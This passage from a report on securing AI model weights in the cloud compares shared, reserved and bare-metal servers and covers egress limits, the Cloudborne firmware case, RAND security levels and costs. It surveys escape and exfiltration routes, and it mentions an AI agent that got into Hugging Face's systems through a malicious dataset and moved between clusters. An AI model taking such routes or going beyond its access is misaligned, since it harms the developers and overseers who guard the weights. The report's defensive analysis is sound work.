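With a limit on outbound data, copying a model's weights off the host would take two weeks instead of minutes, which gives defenders time to notice a host that is constantly sending as much as it can. An intruder could shorten the delay by storing each weight less precisely, which might halve the size of the copy while leaving the model useful.

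The provider should enforce the limit on a network switch or another device that the host cannot control. The limit must also cover traffic to the provider's own storage and to other customers' machines, since an intruder may have rented one of those machines to collect the data. This is difficult when a model runs on several hosts, because the hosts need fast connections to each other, but the provider can keep those connections fast and restrict the points where data leaves the group.

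If untrusted jobs run on separate hosts that have never held model weights, an intruder who escapes onto one of those hosts finds no weights there to read. Untrusted jobs include customers' own programs and code written by AI agents, as well as less obvious work such as building images from customers' Dockerfiles, converting uploaded models and processing datasets. Much of this less obvious work needs no GPU, so a provider can often move it to cheaper servers without leaving expensive hardware idle.

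Renting dedicated servers takes this separation further, but even a provider that shares its machines can reserve some for serving models and others for running strangers' code. The two groups of machines need separate credentials and, preferably, separate clusters. Otherwise, an intruder could use stolen credentials to move from one group to the other, much as the AI agent at Hugging Face moved between clusters.

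## How much does a bare-metal or single-tenant server help?

A provider can keep untrusted jobs away from model weights only if it knows which jobs to distrust. A customer can avoid this problem by paying for a server that no other customer uses. A dedicated server keeps out strangers who might exploit a flaw, so it helps even when nobody has reported the flaw and no patch exists.

Such flaws can stay secret for years. RAND cites its 2017 research on zero-days, flaws that the software's developer doesn't yet know about, in which the median time between an exploit developer finding one and an outsider finding it too was five years. RAND also quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is all the code an attacker can reach, and a stranger with no access to a server can reach much less of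 it.

### Four ways to rent a server

A provider can run several customers' virtual machines or containers on one shared host. This is the normal arrangement and the cheapest for small jobs.

The largest H100 virtual machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft also keep other customers' GPU jobs off the server, because each has eight GPUs, which is every GPU in a standard H100 server. But renting all the GPUs doesn't guarantee exclusive use of the server. A customer worried about leaks through the CPU, such as VMScape, should ask whether the provider ever puts a small virtual machine without a GPU on the same server. The provider may also give the server to someone else as soon as the customer shuts the virtual machine down.

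A reserved host is a server sold for one customer's exclusive use, such as Amazon's Dedicated Hosts, Microsoft's Azure Dedicated Host or Google's sole-tenant nodes. The provider's hypervisor still runs on the server, but every virtual machine above it belongs to that customer.

A bare-metal server removes the provider's hypervisor as well. Oracle rents out GPU servers this way. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, runs Kubernetes for its customers on bare-metal servers.

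| Arrangement | Can another customer's code run there at the same time? | Provider's hypervisor | Who patches the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host | Yes | Usually | The provider |
| Virtual machine that fills the host | Probably not, but the customer has to ask | Yes | The provider |
| Reserved host | No | Yes | The provider |
| Bare-metal server | No, unless the customer lets it in | No | The customer, unless the provider manages the operating system |

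Bare metal keeps strangers out no better than a reserved host does. The two differ more in what happens after someone breaks into the customer's own software. An intruder with root on bare metal can attack the server's firmware directly, while one in a virtual machine must first get through the hypervisor. But bare metal also removes the provider's hypervisor, which is where an administrator could most easily read the customer's memory.

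A bare-metal customer may also have to do its own patching. RAND asks organisations at the third of its five security levels to install critical updates on production systems within seven days. OVHcloud took 11 days to restart its hosts after Januscape, although a customer with a few dozen servers would have far less to do.

### Which attacks need a stranger on the server?

Most of the attacks described so far start with hostile code on the victim's machine. If no other customer can run code there, an attacker can't simply rent space on the same machine, as Shao and colleagues did cheaply on Azure Functions. The table shows what changes for each type of attack and who might still carry it out.

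| Attack | Effect of having only one customer on the server | Who might still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Container escapes, including Copy Fail and the runc and Container Toolkit flaws | Other customers can't start a container there | Someone who gets the customer to run a hostile image, model or program |
| GPU driver flaws, including the one behind CUDA de Grâce | Other customers can't send commands to the driver | Hostile code in one of the customer's own GPU jobs |
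| vGPU manager flaws | The provider has no need for vGPU if one customer has every GPU | One of the customer's own users, if the customer divides the GPUs with vGPU |
| Hypervisor escapes and PwnEscape | Other customers have no guest on the host | An intruder in one of the customer's own guests |
| VMScape and L1TF Reloaded | Other customers can't time the server's CPU | An intruder in one of the customer's own guests |
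| GPU Rowhammer | Other customers can't hammer the GPU's memory | Hostile code in one of the customer's own GPU jobs |
| Reading data left in GPU memory | Other customers can't use the GPU between jobs | The next customer to rent the server, if nobody clears the memory |
| Theft through shared credentials, registries or queues | None | Any customer of the same service |
| TEE.fail and DDRop | None | Anyone who can get to the hardware |

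A dedicated server stops other customers from using almost every escape in this report against the host that holds the weights. The attacker's skill doesn't matter, because even a perfect KVM exploit has to run in a guest on that host. A dedicated server also stops other customers from disrupting the service by crashing the host or the GPU.

The last column matters most to companies that run code from outside. An AI company might rent a whole server to test uploaded models or run programs written by AI agents. The server still has the same flaws, and the company itself has brought in the hostile code.

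### What NVIDIA recommends for shared GPUs

After GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack demonstrated on GPUs, NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction as a precaution, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

GPUBreach changed the risk in April 2026 by giving an attacker control of the host. The Hacker News quoted Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, as saying it had "serious implications" for GPUs with several tenants. The research-computing group OSG (2026) then told its members to avoid sharing GPUs between tenants, which was its own recommendation rather than NVIDIA's.

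NVIDIA updated its guidance in August, after GPUThor had defeated error correction. A summary by OSG (2026) lists five recommendations:

- Turn on error correction on every GPU that supports it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and check that it limits the GPU's access to the host's memory.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets.
- "Review GPU-sharing, tenancy, and workload-isolation controls."

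The last item is the closest this advice comes to single-tenant hosting. The summary contains no instruction to give each customer a separate GPU or server, so an operator could follow the advice and still let strangers share a GPU.

A provider that rents out the workstation cards affected by GPUThor has good reason to isolate customers more strictly. Giving each customer a whole card is not enough if the customers' containers share the host's driver, which GPUBreach attacks. The provider would need to put each customer's card in a separate virtual machine or give each customer a separate server.

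OSG also notes that this problem has no CVE and that a driver update alone won't fully fix it, so an operator whose tools only look for missing patches could miss it.

### When "bare metal" still means sharing

Vercel runs its sandbox service on bare-metal servers from Amazon and is Amazon's only customer on each one. But Vercel starts a Firecracker microVM for each sandbox, so programs from many of its own customers run on the same machine. When Yibelo's PwnEscape attack leaked host memory from Vercel's live service, the lack of an Amazon hypervisor underneath made no difference.

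Vercel is open about this design, but the term "bare metal" describes only what is beneath its operating system, not how many customers' programs run on top of it.

The same confusion can arise with a reserved host. A company that hosts AI models might reserve a server from a cloud provider and run models from 20 of its own customers on it. The cloud provider could correctly call the server single-tenant, even though each customer shares it with 19 others.

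A model's owner should ask whether any other organisation's code can run on the server that holds the weights. The answer has to cover every company between the owner and the hardware, including resellers. It also has to cover containers and short-lived jobs, which a salesperson may not think of as tenants.

### Earlier and later customers

A dedicated server has one customer at a time, but it may have had dozens before that. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium described a weakness called Cloudborne, through which a change made by one customer could remain on the server when the next one arrived.

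Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from SoftLayer, a hosting business that IBM had bought and made part of its cloud. The server had a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets a provider manage a server remotely and even reinstall its operating system. Eclypsium made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, altering one bit inside a comment, and created an extra administrator account on the BMC. It then returned the server.

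Eclypsium rented servers through a different customer account until it got the same machine again, which it recognised by the serial number. IBM's cleaning process had deleted the extra account but left the altered firmware. The BMC also still had its old logs and root password. A previous customer could have kept that password, and a new customer could have used the logs to learn what the previous one had done.

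The experiment showed that the cleaning process would have missed malicious firmware, though Eclypsium didn't plant working malware or take another customer's data. Since a BMC can read the server's memory and send data over the network, such firmware could have spied on whoever rented the machine next. Eclypsium had chosen a data centre with few machines of that type, which made it easier to get the same server back.

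IBM released a firmware update and rated the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*, but Eclypsium calculated a CVSS score of 9.3, which counts as critical. The Register (2019) pointed out that Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it had an interest in stressing the danger. Even so, IBM's rating is hard to defend, because the service gives a series of strangers full control of the same server.

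It is less clear how quickly IBM fixed the problem. Eclypsium first reported it in September 2018 and said it had seen no sign of a fix by 16 February 2019. On 26 February, the day after IBM announced its response, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to IBM's bare-metal servers, according to Tech Monitor.

Cloudborne is more than seven years old and doesn't show how providers clean their servers today. Some have since made this kind of attack harder. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro servers so that software on the main processor can't rewrite the firmware, even when a customer rents the whole machine. A GPU server has more parts to check than the one Eclypsium tested, since its GPUs, network cards and disks all have their own firmware.

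A customer can't judge the cleaning process by looking at a fresh operating system, because SoftLayer's servers had one too. It has to ask the provider some specific questions:

- Does the provider rewrite or verify the firmware of every component between customers?
- Does it change the BMC's passwords and delete its logs?
- Does it clear GPU memory and erase the local disks?

The customer can also encrypt the weight files on the local disk and keep the key elsewhere, so that the next customer can't read the weights even if the provider forgets to erase the disk.

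Longer rentals reduce this risk. A company that keeps one server for two years has to trust only two handovers, at the start and the end, while one that rents by the hour may get a different second-hand machine every day. Virtual machines help too, because a customer normally has to escape from one before tampering with the firmware. In this respect, a host that has run only virtual machines may be safer to inherit than one that the provider has rented out as bare metal.

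### What a dedicated server still shares

The storage service that holds a model's weights and the service that protects its keys may each have thousands of customers. An attacker with the right credentials can take the weights through these services without accessing the dedicated server.

In tests of AI services, Wiz found six weaknesses, all of which exposed other customers through shared systems or credentials. A reserved server would probably not have prevented any of them unless the provider had also separated that customer's credentials, queues and storage from those of other customers. At DigitalOcean, for example, if a victim had reserved a server inside the same Kubernetes cluster, an attacker could have escaped on a different server and used the cluster's credentials to reach the victim's secrets.

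Single-tenant servers may still share network switches with other customers' servers. This matters for large models, which run on several servers that exchange data over fast network connections. A customer who reserves servers should ask which other machines can connect to them, and should encrypt traffic that leaves the reserved group.

Neither bare metal nor a reserved host removes the risk from the provider's management systems. The provider's staff can use the BMC to restart a bare-metal server or install a different operating system, and an intruder who takes over the management network may be able to do the same. This is one reason to combine either option with confidential computing.

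The customer's own software is often a more immediate danger than other customers. The malicious dataset that let an AI agent into Hugging Face's systems would have been just as dangerous on a dedicated server. A dedicated server keeps other companies' code off the machine, but an AI company's weights are still at risk if it runs its own untrusted jobs on the machines that hold them.

### What weight-security standards require

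RAND's 2024 study sets out security measures for five levels of protection. The third is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, the fourth to stop most ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and the fifth to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND describes the levels as a way to compare security measures with likely results, not as a formal standard.

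In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for the fifth level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would keep a developer's most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", closed parts of a network that has no outside connections.

| Benchmark | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 1 | Weights mostly in "cloud instances of standard cloud providers" | Whether other customers may use the same machine |
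| RAND, level 2 | Weights "exclusively on servers, not on local devices" | Whether other customers may use the same machine |
| RAND, level 3 | Machines that store weights or keys "do not use devices shared with other organizations" | Whether a server that only loads weights into memory is "storing" them |
| RAND, level 4 | "at least a separate room for the organization's hardware" | Which cloud providers could offer this |
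| RAND, level 5 | A "completely isolated network", or special tamper-proof devices that never release the weights | How to build those devices |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft for level 5 | Weight Enclaves as "separate physical and logical domains" | Whether this means a separate rack, room or building |

Sharing a server with other customers becomes unacceptable at the third level. RAND doesn't ask for bare metal, so a reserved host with the provider's hypervisor should be enough. A virtual machine that fills a host might also be enough in practice, but the customer would need the provider to confirm that nobody else can use that host.

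Taken literally, the rule covers every device that stores weights or the keys that protect them, not just the GPU server. A company could rent a dedicated server for its model and still break the rule by keeping the weights in ordinary cloud storage, where other customers' data is on the same machines. RAND separately asks for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and gives Amazon's GovCloud as an example. Using such a network would not by itself give the customer a private server.

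RAND also says that these devices should not share a machine with "less-secure applications or uses", which rules out the customer's own risky programs as well as those of other companies. A developer that tests agents' code on the same server as its best model would not meet this standard, even in a data center it owned.

The wording about storage leaves a gap. A provider could argue that a server doesn't store the weights if it receives them over the network, holds them in GPU memory and never writes them to disk. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, since many of the attacks in this report would reach the weights in memory. RAND closes the gap at the fourth level by referring to devices that "store or access" weights.

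RAND wants the separate room at that level to prevent someone from placing equipment nearby to pick up signals that the hardware gives off. An ordinary dedicated server in a shared hall would not prevent this. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its fourth level and suggests that a customer may need a "more boutique service".

At the fifth level, renting a server is no longer the main issue. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet meet this level, and the new draft is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes that a host may be compromised even inside an enclave, so it calls for AI chips that can block their host from reading their memory. The chips should also reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, which would help against a GPU version of Cloudborne.

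The draft treats untrusted code much as RAND does. It bans interactive programming inside the enclaves and allows only code that the developer has tested and signed. AI models can still write and run research experiments, but only in confined machines elsewhere on the network. The draft's rule on dividing up the network doesn't mention other cloud customers, who would have no obvious place on it because the draft bans all outside connections. That ban also means the draft offers little help to a company that wants to serve a public chatbot from rented machines.

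These documents are a limited guide to what AI developers do. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both documents include a caveat that contributors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation. Neither shows that any particular developer keeps its model weights on dedicated hosts.

The experts RAND consulted agreed about the first two levels, disagreed about some details of the third, and disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the third level would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow down the most capable states.

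### When is a dedicated server worth the cost?

The extra cost depends mainly on how much of the server the customer would have used anyway. Suppose each server has eight GPUs, and the provider charges the same hourly price per GPU whether or not the customer rents the whole server.

| GPUs the customer needs | GPUs it must rent | Extra cost | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 700% | 88% |
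| 6 | 8 | 33% | 25% |
| 13 | 16 | 23% | 19% |
| 16 | 16 | None | None |

A one-terabyte model, which needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would probably use all 16 in practice. A company with a very large model may therefore pay little or nothing extra for exclusive use. Even if three GPUs stayed idle all year at an assumed price of $3 per hour each, they would cost:

3 × $3 × 8,760 = $78,840

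RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models. Leaving three GPUs idle for security costs little by comparison, but the cost grows with the number of copies. A company running 100 copies of the model would pay almost $8 million a year for idle GPUs.

Changing demand can cost more than an awkward fit. A service that needs ten servers at its busiest hour but four on average pays for two and a half times as much capacity as it uses if it reserves all ten. It could rent shared machines for the busy hours instead, but that would put copies of its weights on the kind of host it was trying to avoid. A better way to save money is to fill the quiet hours with other work that the company trusts just as much, such as evaluating its own models with its own code.

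Maintenance raises costs because a customer with only its own servers can't borrow a spare from the shared pool. If it normally needs two servers and keeps a third ready for updates, its costs rise by 50%. With 20 servers, one spare adds only 5%. But the customer gains more control over when to restart, which is valuable if a long training job is running.

The benefit is harder to quantify. There is no public case of anyone stealing model weights through an escape, so a company can't estimate the chance of a theft from past incidents. The lack of public cases is a poor reason to dismiss the risk for a valuable secret model, since a theft might go undetected.

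The case for a dedicated server is much weaker when anyone can download the model. RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies once a developer has released the weights. The owner of a service that runs such a model may still want a dedicated server to protect customers' prompts or access tokens, but could often protect those more cheaply by handling credentials better.

A company with one small private model has the hardest choice, because reserving a whole server would mean paying for eight GPUs to use one. A reasonable compromise is to rent a single GPU by pass-through, inside the company's own virtual machine. Other customers can't use that GPU or its driver, but they can still attack the host through the hypervisor, the network code or the CPU. If the company has several small models that it trusts equally, it can put them on one reserved server and spread the cost across them.
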